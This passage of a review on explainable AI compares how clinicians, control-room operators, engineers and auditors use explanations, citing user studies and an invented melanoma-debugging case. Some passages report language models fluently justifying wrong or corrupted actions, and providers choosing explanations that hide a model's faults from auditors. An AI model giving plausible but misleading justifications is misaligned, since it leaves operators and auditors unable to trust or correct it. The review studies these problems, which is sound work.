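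In the 2024 dermatology study, when clinicians and the program both diagnosed melanoma, clinicians trusted the program more if it named the same features they had chosen (correlation 0.23). But whether the reasons match is weak evidence of whether the diagnosis is right, because clinicians rarely chose the same features as one another. On a scale from 0 (no reasons in common) to 1 (identical reasons), pairs of clinicians averaged 0.28, and clinicians and the program averaged 0.27.

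### Validation or explanation

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi and colleagues (2021) favour thorough internal and external validation over explanations. As Chanda and colleagues summarise their argument, such validation can address doubts about a model's reliability while avoiding the problems that explanations introduce. Internal validation tests a model on patients from the same source as the training data who were not used in training, and external validation tests it on patients from elsewhere. Similarly, doctors already accept many drugs because trials show that they work, even where nobody fully understands how.

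The trials support much of this argument. Clinicians who saw the biased X-ray model one patient at a time mostly failed to recover from its errors. Anyone who compared its predictions with confirmed diagnoses, separately for patients over and under 80, would soon have found the bias. A list of correct answers would have exposed the failing heart-sound program just as easily. It made four errors in its second block of ten recordings, and a program that is really 96% accurate would make four or more errors in fewer than one in 2,000 such blocks. In their 2026 paper on oversight, Gaube and colleagues accordingly distinguish the radiologist who corrects a single report from the people who monitor a system's performance across many cases.

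Plass and colleagues, who argue for causability, reply that accuracy figures can be "dramatically misleading" when a model is used on data that differ from its training and test data. This is common in pathology because laboratories stain and scan slides differently. A model may also reach high accuracy through a shortcut that works in both the training and test data, which validation will not expose. Chanda and colleagues agree that validation is important but think clinicians also need explanations to develop justified trust and improve their diagnoses.

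Part of this reply is an argument for better validation. If a laboratory's stain causes the program to make errors, testing it on that laboratory's slides will reveal them without any explanation. But a pathologist can't learn from validation whether today's patient is among the 10% for whom a 90% accurate program is wrong. Validation also doesn't help with a patient unlike anyone in the test data, or in the weeks between the arrival of a new scanner and the next test.

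Explanations could fill this gap if they helped clinicians reject wrong advice, but the trials have not shown that they do. Spitzer and colleagues, Jabbour and colleagues, and the 2024 dermatology study each reported results for wrong or biased advice separately, and none found that explanations made clinicians clearly better at resisting it than the AI's output alone. Proponents of causability can fairly answer that these trials used fixed explanations, not interfaces that let a clinician ask what would change the diagnosis. Until a trial tests such an interface with wrong advice, a hospital has firmer grounds for relying on validation of the AI with its own patients than on its clinicians' ability to spot errors from explanations.

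## Control-room operators acting under time pressure

A control-room operator also has to decide whether to act on an AI's output, but the system she supervises keeps changing while she decides. Suppose the pressure reading for a methanol tank in a chemical plant suddenly drops. The pressure may really have fallen because the nitrogen that maintains it has stopped flowing. Or the reading may be wrong, either because the sensor is faulty or because software corrupted the value on its way to the screen. If the pressure has fallen, she should restore the nitrogen, but if the reading is wrong, extra nitrogen could overpressurize the tank.

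Power-grid operators face the same uncertainty about electricity demand readings. Air traffic controllers and pilots more often have to judge a proposed action, such as a new heading for an aircraft or an airport to divert to.

### The cost of reading an explanation

Efficiency, one of the three parts of causability, matters more in a control room than in most clinics, because an operator's correct action may come too late, while a pathologist can usually spend another minute on a slide without harming the patient. In a hypothetical example, an explanation raises the share of alarms that operators handle correctly from 80% to 88% but takes 20 seconds to read, and in 10% of cases the plant shuts down during those 20 seconds. Operators would then act correctly and in time on only 79% of alarms, slightly fewer than the 80% without the explanation.

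Delays are just as dangerous in air traffic control. Controllers must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. When two airliners fly towards each other, each at 450 knots, the distance between them shrinks by 3.75 nautical miles in 15 seconds.

Definitions of explainability in aviation include timing. Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, quote the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which requires information "with appropriate timing". Würfel (2026), in *Operational explainability of AI*, requires that pilots be able to understand an AI's results while doing their tasks on the flight deck.

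*Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (2023) recommends informing controllers when no aircraft are in conflict and the workload is light. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a display that lets controllers replay how an AI agent resolved each conflict. The display is meant for training and review because its detail would impose an "unnecessary cognitive burden" during routine work.

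Cartocci and colleagues also describe earlier research in which explanations were most valuable when controllers disagreed with the AI or had to document a decision. When controllers agreed with it, explanations were often unnecessary and could overload them. This favours displays that give a short reason first and more detail on request. But resolving a disagreement takes time, so an operator may need the longer explanation when she has the least time to read it.

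### Detectors that decide and a language model that explains

Klymenko (2026), in *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, describes a system for telling a real change from a bad reading. Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024), in *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, had earlier proposed a similar division of labour, in which a diagnostic tool finds the fault and a language model explains it. Klymenko's system works in four steps:

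1. Detectors examine the readings. These are fixed statistical tests that always give the same result for the same data. They attribute the change to the process, the instrument or the data path, or leave the cause undetermined. Values outside the declared range, for example, indicate corruption in the data path.
2. A language model on a local computer receives the detectors' decision, their evidence and a list of permitted next checks, two for each possible decision. It replies with the cause, a short explanation and one of the checks.
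3. Software tests the reply against six rules.
4. If the reply passes, the operator sees it. If it breaks a rule or never arrives, she sees a standard text that gives the cause and its meaning, two lines of evidence, the times and a check.

| Rule | What the reply must do | Rejections in 1,300 replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Format | Follow the required structure | 4 |
| Cause | Name the cause the detectors decided on | 0 |
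| Numbers | Use only numbers from the facts supplied, allowing for rounding | 0 |
| Next check | Recommend a check that belongs to that cause | 0 |
| Contradiction | Assert no other cause | 0 |
| Length | Stay within 80 words | 0 |

Klymenko tested the system on 260 simulated incidents involving the level in a tank or the temperature of a heated vessel. Four language models explained every incident, one of them through two software frameworks, which gave 1,300 replies. Four replies failed, each only because it lacked a closing bracket. The models' instructions included the rules, so there were few errors for the rules to detect. The rules would matter more if a later model or prompt produced worse replies.

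The rules make an explanation agree with the detectors, which identified the true cause in 234 incidents (90%) and failed to identify it in 26. In those 26, every explanation that passed repeated the detectors' decision and read as fluently as the rest. The four rejected replies all concerned incidents that the detectors had left undetermined, so at least four of the 26 errors did not involve a false cause.

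Letting the language models decide would be worse than relying on the detectors. The models found the true cause in 47% to 59% of incidents when given the detectors' evidence without the detectors' decision, and in 5% to 41% when given only the raw readings. An operator might do better than the detectors because she can consult neighbouring sensors and maintenance logs, which the detectors do not use.

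The rules also cannot check what a sentence means. Two explanations said a value had been stuck for 40 seconds, but 40 seconds was the time between the first trigger and the detectors' decision. They passed because the number 40 appeared in the facts. Klymenko rated 50 of the accepted explanations himself and judged 46 faithful.

Many explanations also contained nothing an operator could check. The smallest model took about a quarter of a second, but it mostly restated what the cause meant, and only 14% of its explanations quoted a measurement from the evidence. The largest model quoted one in 65% of its explanations but took about 15 seconds. The standard text always includes evidence and can appear at once, so it may be more useful than the smallest model's prose. No operators took part in the test, so it cannot show which text they would understand better or whether either would help them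 notice that the detectors were wrong.

### Fluent explanations of corrupted readings

*Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) studies a system with no independent check on its readings. An AI agent tracked electricity demand in Germany and adjusted generation, and a language model explained each adjustment in a sentence. Because the model was explaining a separate agent, the researchers could compare its text with the agent's actual estimate of demand. They tested three older models: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini.

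The first test added 600 megawatts to ten consecutive hourly readings. The agent's estimate drifted by up to 490 megawatts, about 0.9% of the grid's capacity. None of the 30 explanations mentioned a problem. One described the agent's reaction to a false reading as "a routine response to a near-term demand uptick". This was a faithful account of why the agent had increased generation, but an operator would have needed to know whether demand had actually risen.

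The error was also hard to spot because that false reading was 480 megawatts above the forecast, and the agent's forecasts were off by 403 megawatts on average. The language model received one hour of data at a time and was not instructed to look for anomalies. Raval and colleagues tested only one size of error and did not run a simple statistical detector for comparison. They acknowledge that the drift may have been too small for any sensible detector to flag.

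In the second test, each language model explained 20 adjustments that went in the wrong direction. GPT-4o and Claude each justified 16 of them, and Gemini justified 19. The prompt encouraged this because it contained a question about why the agent had chosen the action and an instruction to focus on practical implications, "not the math". The adjustments were at most 5 megawatts on a grid of about 50,000, so none would have done harm.

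Raval and colleagues assume that explanations like these would mislead an operator. Much of the paper's argument depends on this assumption, but they state that they did not test it. They suggest that even a study in which about ten people tried to identify the corrupted cases would show whether it holds.

### Explaining an action taken in advance

Some controllers act on a forecast, so the current readings may not show why they acted. A model predictive controller simulates the system some hours ahead, finds the cheapest series of actions that keeps it within its limits, carries out the first action and then repeats the calculation. It may turn on the heating in a greenhouse that is still warm enough. In one such case, LIME's explanation was that the current and outside temperatures were low.

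*Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif, 2026) presents a method that looks for the limit that made the controller's action necessary. The method uses a graph of physical effects, patterns in past data, and the controller's figures for how much each limit adds to the cost. It then reruns the controller's calculation without the suspected limit to see whether the action changes, and a language model puts the result into words. In the greenhouse case, the explanation was that without heating the temperature would fall to 17.5°C by 10:30, below the minimum of 18°C.

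An operator could check this against the forecast, which is a clear advantage over LIME's answer. But the explanation calls 18°C a safety limit, while the paper describes 14°C as the greenhouse's safety limit and 18°C as the bottom of its comfort range. An operator handling several alarms would need to know whether 18°C is a matter of safety or comfort.

Seven people used five-point scales to rate the method's explanations for a greenhouse, a building and a chemical plant. Four were control engineers with three to eight years of experience, one was a mathematician and two were psychologists.

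| Quality | Average rating out of 5 | Agreement between raters (Krippendorff's alpha) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clarity | 3.43 | 0.26 |
| Accuracy | 3.29 | 0.12 |
| Trust | 3.21 | 0.14 |
| Usefulness | 3.08 | not reported |

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. These raters hardly agreed even on technical accuracy, so the averages are weak evidence of whether the explanations were correct. Naagarajan and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the raters' different backgrounds and argue that comparisons between methods are more informative. The raters chose the new method over LIME 62% of the time and over SHAP 67% of the time when asked which explanation would better support their decisions in a live control room.

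These ratings are still opinions, and the paper does not describe any of the raters as an operator. In a timing test, an explanation took 8.3 seconds on average to generate, mostly because of the language model. A fixed template would cut this to under two seconds. Naagarajan and colleagues leave studies of operators' performance to future work.

### Experiments that recorded operators' actions

Few experiments have measured what operators do with such support. In the most detailed, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, had 92 people run a simulated formaldehyde plant and analysed the results of 87. Most were master's students in chemical engineering. The first of four groups had a basic alarm system, and the second had one that filtered out less critical alarms. The third group had the filtered alarms and on-screen procedures, and the fourth also had an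 AI panel that named the fault, warned of its consequences and listed the steps to take. Comparing the third and fourth groups, with 21 people in each, shows the effect of the AI panel:

| Fault | Reaction time with the AI panel | Recovery time with the AI panel | Consequences for the plant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pressure control fails | shorter (p < 0.001) | shorter (p < 0.001) | no difference |
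| Main nitrogen supply fails | shorter (p < 0.001) | shorter (p < 0.001) | less serious (p = 0.004) |
| Cooling control fails, with a flood of alarms | no clear difference (p = 0.153) | not measured | no clear difference (p = 0.276) |

For the third fault, participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes while a colleague made repairs outside the control room. The AI panel led them to acknowledge more alarms but had no other significant effect. Filtering the alarms may have been more useful, because the second group let the reactor reach its critical temperature alarm less often than the first (p = 0.034). However, this was one of about thirty comparisons between those groups and could be due to chance.

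*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) examined data from 47 participants in the same simulator. Averaged over the three faults, people with the AI panel acted faster than people without it and recovered the plant about as well, but they were less aware of the plant's state. Eye tracking showed that they concentrated more on the AI's suggestions than on the procedures. The panel seems to have helped them act but not understand, which would mean low causability. But the panel gave the diagnosis and the instructions together, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of explaining the fault from that of telling people what to do.

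Abbas and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which 32 graduate students used a support system to identify the right procedure for abnormal events in a nuclear plant. Their errors and decision time both fell by 25%.

Cartocci and colleagues tested 11 experienced air traffic controllers and 10 students near the end of their training. An algorithm proposed ways to keep aircraft apart, with or without a heatmap as explanation. With the heatmap, recordings of brain activity indicated a lower workload, and participants were more willing to use the system. The study was designed to measure workload and acceptance, and did not test whether heatmaps help controllers reject a bad proposal.

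Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, asked controllers to think aloud while they watched two AI agents direct simulated traffic. The display marked the aircraft that each agent had treated as relevant to its decision. This let the controllers find a fault in one agent, which had treated a faster aircraft behind a slower one as a risk, although the faster aircraft was gaining at only 12 knots and would need 25 minutes to gain 5 nautical miles. The other agent's display also included its plans for all the aircraft, which drew the comment that it was "a lot to interpret". The controllers only watched, so the sessions did not show whether they would have intervened in time.

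### What a test with operators would need

A proper test would need the same three arms as the one for the liver program, with trained operators responding to alarms in a simulator. In some of the cases with wrong diagnoses, the system should mistake a failed sensor for a change in the process. The simulator would record each action, its timing and what happened to the plant. Researchers would also ask operators during the run what they thought the cause was, since someone can take the right steps without knowing why.

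Collecting enough wrong diagnoses would be difficult. If the system were wrong 10% of the time, 21 operators who each handled three faults would see only about six wrong diagnoses in total. Collecting 100 in each arm would take 1,000 runs per arm. If each run lasted 15 to 18 minutes, as in the formaldehyde experiment, each arm would need 250 to 300 hours in the simulator.

A control-room study could save time by stopping most runs once the operator has decided what to do. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), pilots in a flight simulator chose an airport to divert to after an incident, using one of three forms of AI support or a baseline display. They announced their choice but did not have to fly there. If they asked, the researchers told them which airports the airline preferred, so they could weigh the AI's advice against information it had not considered. A control-room study would still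 have to continue some runs to the end, to find out how often the right action came too late.

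## Engineers finding and repairing faults

Engineers usually have to fix a model that makes too many mistakes, rather than decide about a single output. They need to know whether the model relies on the wrong cue, where the fault lies, and whether a given change will repair the fault. It may be in the training images, their labels, the choice of input variables, the model's weights, or the software that prepares each input, and each needs a different repair.

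Unlike most operators, an engineer can test an explanation. If a heatmap suggests that the model responds to one part of an image, she can alter that part and run the model again, whereas a control-room operator cannot change the pressure in a tank to check a diagnosis. As long as the engineer runs the test, a wrong explanation wastes an afternoon rather than harming a patient. She can therefore use explanations that are often wrong, if they help her find the fault sooner. Guo and colleagues' theorem implies that an explanation adds no information to the model and the data, so the most it can do for someone with access to both is shorten the search.

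An engineer also needs a deeper understanding than an operator does. In *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025) compare a driver, who knows how to operate a car, with a mechanic, who knows how it works and can fix it.

### Surgical ink around a mole

Surgeons often draw on the skin around a mole before they remove it. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes earlier research in which a network switched its classification of several harmless moles to melanoma when there was ink beside them. Its specificity, the share of harmless moles it correctly called harmless, fell significantly. The melanoma classifier that Plass and colleagues mention may have the same kind of fault. The following case, in which all the numbers are invented, shows how an engineer could trace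 and repair it.

A clinic sends the engineer photographs of 400 harmless moles, 100 of them marked with ink. The model classifies 30 of the 300 unmarked moles (10%) and 45 of the 100 marked ones (45%) as melanoma. Heatmaps for several of the false alarms are bright over the ink, which suggests that ink raises the model's score. But surgeons mark the moles they intend to remove, and these probably look more suspicious than the rest, so the model might have misclassified them even without the ink.

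To separate the two possibilities, she takes the 270 unmarked moles that the model got right, adds ink to the photographs and runs the model again. It now classifies 108 (40%) as melanoma. As a control, she adds skin-coloured strokes of the same shape, which change the output for only 8 (3%). The moles are the same in both tests, so the ink is responsible. She then edits the ink out of the 45 false alarms on marked moles. The model now gets 33 of them right, so the other 12 have a different cause.

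Next she looks for the source of the fault. In the training set, 30% of the melanomas have ink around them, but only 5% of the harmless moles do. She also checks whether the marked moles are labelled correctly and whether the software crops photographs so tightly that ink fills the frame. The labels and cropping are correct, so the fault lies in the choice of training images. She adds ink to enough photographs of harmless moles to make it equally common in both groups, then retrains the model.

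The retrained model may have learned to distinguish her digital ink from real ink, in which case the repair would fail in the clinic. She therefore measures it on photographs of new patients, with real ink:

| New photographs | Errors before the repair | Errors after the repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 harmless moles without ink | 30 | 33 |
| 100 harmless moles with ink | 45 | 14 |
| 100 melanomas without ink | 13 | 13 |
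| 100 melanomas with ink | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 92 | 72 |

She was right about the fault, since false alarms on marked moles have fallen almost to the rate for unmarked ones. But the model now misses 25 melanomas instead of 17, because the ink had been helping it recognise them. The repair prevents 28 false alarms and causes 8 missed melanomas, so it does more harm than good if missing a melanoma is more than 3.5 times as bad as a false alarm. She will have to lower the model's threshold for reporting melanoma, or improve the model another way, and measure again.

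She got only the initial hypothesis from the heatmaps, and she might have reached it just as quickly by looking at the 75 false alarms together.

### Which faults heatmaps reveal

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted faults in image classifiers to find out which faults heatmaps expose. They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells a dog-breed classifier. The testers saw images, predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. A model without faults received median ratings of 4, 4 and 3 with three heatmap methods.

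| Planted fault | What the heatmaps showed | How the testers judged the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Backgrounds that give away the class | The background, correctly | Unsure, with medians of 2, 2 and 3 |
| Wrong labels on some training images | Much the same as with the right labels | Rejected it, with medians of 1, 2 and 1 |
| Weights reset to random values | No change with some methods when the upper layers were reset | Rejected it |
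| Images of a kind absent from the training data | Often much the same as for a suitable model | Rejected it |

(The tests of the heatmaps used other image models, not the dog-breed classifier.)

For the fault in the first row, the researchers placed every bird against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The trained model classified pictures of sky and bamboo with no animal in them with 97% accuracy. Heatmaps clearly marked the background, yet the testers hesitated most over this fault. They rejected the other faulty models mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong.

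Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people might rely less on a model's predictions in a field they do not know. An engineer who cannot read X-rays, for example, could not spot wrong diagnoses by eye. But she usually has labelled test data and can count the errors without heatmaps. Heatmaps would be most useful for a fault that leaves accuracy on the test data high, such as a shortcut that also works on that data.

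To find wrong labels, engineers need a different kind of explanation, one that traces a model's behaviour to particular training examples. *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024) reports interviews with 10 AI practitioners, followed by a survey of 31 people. It identifies model developers, rather than model users, as a key group for these explanations. It also distinguishes between the examples that would change the model's behaviour most if removed and those that would change it most if given more weight in training. An engineer who suspects wrong labels needs to know the effect of removing examples, because she is deciding which ones to correct or delete.

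### Cues that the engineer does not suspect

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied cues that an engineer has no reason to look for, unlike ink on skin, which is easy to see and suspect. They trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, and added one of three cues to the images of a single class: a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background.

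They measured reliance on a cue much as the engineer did with the ink. They added the cue to clean images that the model had assigned to other classes, and computed how often it switched to the class linked with the cue. They called a model faulty if this score was above 0.85, and normal if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class. (The invented melanoma model, at 0.40, would be neither.)

When an X-ray contained the tag, heatmaps from the faulty model marked it, but heatmaps from a normal model, which ignored the tag, often did too. The researchers scored how closely each heatmap matched an ideal one that marked only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. For hand X-rays, four heatmap methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 with the faulty model and 0.46 to 0.61 with the normal one. For dogs, the ranges overlapped, at 0.71 to 0.88 and 0.73 to 0.81, so a highlighted tag was hardly evidence that a model relied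 on it. No method reliably revealed the blur.

TCAV, which measures how strongly an output depends on a concept the user supplies, was less prone to false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but when they tested only medical concepts, its results for the faulty and normal models looked alike.

In the accompanying experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. The researchers warned some of them about possible false cues. These are the median ratings out of 5:

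| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective without a warning. The median ratings are slightly more favourable, because heatmaps and TCAV lowered the faulty model's rating by a point, to 3, and left the normal model's at 4. But a rating of 3 would not stop a faulty model from reaching a hospital. The influential training examples lowered both ratings equally, which suggests that they made people more doubtful but no better at telling the two models apart.

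These results weaken the case for using explanations to debug models. An engineer who already suspects the tag can test it without an explanation, by pasting it onto clean images and counting how many outputs change. An explanation would be most useful for suggesting a cue she had not thought of, but these methods did worst at that.

Later work has qualified this finding but not overturned it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Montero and colleagues, 2022) argues that existing evaluations have serious weaknesses, that some post-hoc explanations may help to detect unknown cues, and that new techniques are needed to make better use of the information in explanations. Some of the 2022 results fit this view. On hand X-rays without the tag, three of the four heatmap methods produced only weakly similar maps for the faulty and normal models (0.35 to 0.39), so the fault may have left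 a trace even without the tag. But an engineer who has only the faulty model cannot make this comparison, and a difference between the maps would not show her what the cue was.

Engineers may also be able to choose better methods before they look for a fault. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) planted a cue in a model and compared heatmap methods. One method did better than another on computed tests of faithfulness and also showed the planted cue more clearly. If this holds for other models, engineers could use such tests to discard weak methods. However, the researchers knew what the cue was, and they compared images, not the conclusions people drew from them.

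### How data scientists read the tools

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company look for faults in a dataset and a model. The data came from a 1994 US census, and the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Five of them used SHAP, and the other six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which people can read directly because it adds up a separate curve for each variable.

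Earlier interviews had given the researchers a list of six common problems, and they built these into the exercise. Four were defects in the data:

| Planted defect | Participants who noticed, out of 11 |
| --- | --- |
| Age changed to 38, the average, for 10% of the high earners | 4 |
| Three different names for federal employees | 1 |
| Education included twice, in different forms | 3 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary ranges | 3 |

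That makes 11 detections out of a possible 44, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as a detection. Participants did better on the other two problems, which the questions raised more directly. Ten doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would work well today, and eight recognised that explanations of 20 misclassified people were not enough to show how to improve the model. On average, participants identified 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

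One participant noticed that being 38 seemed to raise a person's income and accepted it, saying "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Another ran a statistical test on age, found that it agreed with SHAP, and was satisfied. But the test and SHAP both used the corrupted ages, so they would have agreed whether or not the ages were genuine. Checking some of the 38-year-olds against their original records could have shown that the ages were wrong.

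Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the variable names on the charts so that the least important variables appeared most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they did not voice significantly more suspicions or rate the model as less ready for deployment. About two thirds of all participants considered it ready. People read the GAM charts more accurately than the SHAP charts. People missed faults while using these tools, but neither study included a group without them, so the results do not show whether the tools made people miss more.

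Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, compared 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists who explored Titanic passenger data using SHAP. Experts began with hypotheses about the data and consulted SHAP selectively, while novices relied on its charts to decide what to explore. Novices answered 80.9% of the questions about the model correctly and experts 74.2%, but with so few people this difference could easily be due to chance. The questions tested how well people interpreted the model's output, not whether they could find faults.

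The experts' habit is right for testing a suspected cue such as ink. But Naqvi and colleagues also found it rigid, and people who test only their own hypotheses will not find a cue they never suspected. Novices might find one through open exploration, but they risk accepting whatever the charts seem to show.

### What data scientists ask for

In *How to explain it to data scientists?*, Degen, Min and Nagaraja (2025) interviewed 12 data scientists at Siemens about an imagined system that builds models, monitors them in use and proposes repairs. In the first of two studies, the participants criticised a draft of the explanations. In the second, the same 12 people chose which parts would serve various purposes.

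Engineers in a study by Degen and colleagues wanted to see evidence of a symptom in the raw data, along with when and where it occurs. One example was a performance score that drops on a particular industrial computer every Monday from 6 to 9 in the morning. The engineers also wanted to know the likely cost of a repair and of doing nothing. Degen and colleagues conclude that an explanation should tell a causal story, from the context and symptom to the cause and the repair.

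The participants' choices support this only weakly. For the task of maintaining a model, they selected the ranked list of repairs 41 times and the causal chain only 7 times, out of 153 selections. They may have thought the chain repeated information given elsewhere. Eleven of the 12 agreed that the explanations would help them choose a repair with confidence, but none of them made a repair. Each link in a causal chain is a hypothesis that still has to be tested, so the chain could even do harm if engineers accept it as readily as some of Kaur and colleagues' participants accepted the spike at age 38.

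The Dagstuhl seminar discussed how to evaluate explanations for several purposes, including repairing models. For improving a model, Stumpf and colleagues prioritize performance and the quality of the explanations, including their faithfulness, stability and whether people can act on them. They treat changes in trust as secondary and users' satisfaction as less relevant. They also insist on comparing improvement with and without explanations, because an expert's corrections alone may improve a model.

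In one proposed study, experts would correct a classifier of tumours or skin lesions. They would see 20 images, about three of them misclassified, and some experts would also see explanations. The researchers would then retrain the model with the corrections and test it on separate images. The study would show whether experts notice the errors. But three corrected labels would hardly change a model trained on thousands of images, so the study could easily find no improvement even if the explanations were excellent. It would be more informative if experts could correct the cause of an error, for instance by having the model ignore ink in every image.

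### Faults in language models

These experiments used image classifiers and models of tabular data, so their results may not carry over to language models. Engineers can ask a language model to explain itself in prose, and they can also examine its internal activity. A feature-level explanation names patterns of activity inside the network, and a circuit-level explanation traces how these patterns combine to produce an output. Both take considerable work, which is justified only if they lead to a correct diagnosis or repair more often than simple methods such as changing the prompt or reading through the failures and the training data.

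In Eftekharizadeh's experiment, described earlier, the models' responses almost never mentioned the expert's opinion that had swayed them. An engineer could still find this cause, without suspecting it beforehand, simply by deleting one sentence of the prompt at a time and running the question again. Testing whether the written explanations drew on that opinion was harder, and without Eftekharizadeh's controls an engineer might have spent weeks on a false lead.

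At Dagstuhl, Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI proposed another use for written explanations. A language model writes an argument for its answer, and software then queries the model on whether each fact is true and each inference valid. If the answer is wrong, the engineer can look for the faulty fact or inference and correct it. Clark accepts that the argument may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model answers that whales are fish, and its argument is that all animals living in the sea are fish. After correcting this error, the engineer would have to ask about whales again, since the model might give the same answer with a new argument. She should also ask about dolphins and seals to see whether the correction carries over to other questions.

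A fair test of internal explanations would give two groups of engineers the same faulty language models and the same amount of time. Both groups would have the prompts, the outputs and the training data, but only one would have the internal explanations. Audits for hidden objectives involve a similar search, but the auditors judge the model rather than repair it.

### Measuring an engineer's success

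The most direct measure is whether the engineer finds the fault. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, reports that researchers have used the number of bugs people identify as a measure. Someone who reports a fault everywhere would score well on this measure alone, so a study also needs models without faults.

Researchers should also record how long the search takes and how many false leads the engineer follows. Suppose each lead takes her two hours to test. If one in six leads from heatmaps is right, she will spend about 12 hours testing before she finds the fault. If she first spends four hours reading through the model's failures, and half of the resulting leads are right, she will need about eight hours in all. The heatmaps would then slow her down, even though they take only seconds to produce. Participants' use of generative AI complicates these measurements.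 Naqvi and colleagues had to replace their first recruits after discovering that most of them were using it during the study and knew less than their test scores implied.

Finally, the repair has to work on new data in which the false cue is no longer correlated with the right answer. Suppose the engineer had tested the melanoma model on 300 harmless moles and 100 melanomas from the original hospital, with ink as common in each group as in the training set. At the error rates in the table above, the model would have made about 46 errors both before and after the repair, so the error count would not have shown whether the repair worked.

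## Auditors judging whether a system is acceptable

An auditor has to judge the melanoma model as it stands, whereas an engineer who has repaired it can test it on new photographs and try again if it fails. The auditor decides whether a hospital may use the model or, after an accident, what caused the harm. She may be able to see only the model's outputs, and much of her evidence comes from the provider, the company that developed the model and profits if she approves it.

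An auditor's verdict covers cases nobody has seen yet, so an explanation has high causability for her only if it helps her understand how the system behaves in general.

### Many good explanations and a hidden fault

Suppose the provider of the liver program shows the auditor heatmaps for 300 randomly chosen slides, and she finds a sound medical reason in every one. If a fault affected 1% of slides and the heatmaps always exposed it, a sample of 300 would miss it about 5% of the time (0.99^300). She can therefore be fairly confident that no fault the heatmaps always expose affects more than 1% of slides. But if such a fault affects only 0.5% of slides, perhaps all those from one rarely used scanner, she will miss it 22% of the time. The same is true if a fault affects 1% of slides and the heatmaps expose it on only half of them.

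These figures hold only if the slides were selected at random. If the provider chose them, the heatmaps show only that the provider could find 300 cases that look acceptable. The assumption that heatmaps expose a fault even half the time is also probably optimistic. Adebayo and colleagues found that people seldom rejected a faulty model unless someone had warned them about false cues.

The auditor would learn more from slides chosen to expose a fault. She could have 100 slides scanned on both the old and new scanners and count how many diagnoses change. This test needs no explanation of any output, but she has to suspect the scanner first.

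### Explanations from a provider with opposed interests

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative from adversarial uses of explanations. A company and its engineers looking for a bug all want the explanation that reveals most. But a bank that refuses a loan to an applicant who suspects discrimination wants an explanation she can't use against it. Bordt and colleagues count medical diagnosis as partly cooperative, because developers and doctors both want a good system. But the developer also wants a regulator's approval, so a heatmap made to help pathologists can become evidence from an interested party when an auditor sees it.

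They argue that an applicant who is refused a loan can contest the decision, or improve her chances next time, only if the explanation she gets is true. But a complicated model has no single true reason for an output. Every post-hoc method makes assumptions about what counts as a reason, and different methods give different answers. For example, it may be true of the model both that the applicant would have got the loan with a higher income and that she would have got it with a different postcode. The bank can give her only the explanation about income, and she will never learn about the postcode.

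Bordt and colleagues show how much choice a provider has over which explanation to give. On a standard German credit dataset, a common type of black-box model allowed more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet SHAP could explain the same prediction differently depending on the model. SHAP explanations of a breast-cancer model with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same type of model trained on random labels. An auditor who relied on the explanations might approve a model that had learned nothing about cancer, although counting its errors would expose it. Providers can also manipulate explanations deliberately.

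Bordt and colleagues argue that the examiner must be able to submit her own cases to check whether the explanations have anything to do with the decisions. Once she can do that, they argue, she no longer needs the provider's explanations. For example, she could submit 1,000 pairs of loan applications that differ only in the postcode. If the two applications received different decisions in, say, 120 of the pairs, she would know that the postcode matters, whatever reasons the bank gives its customers.

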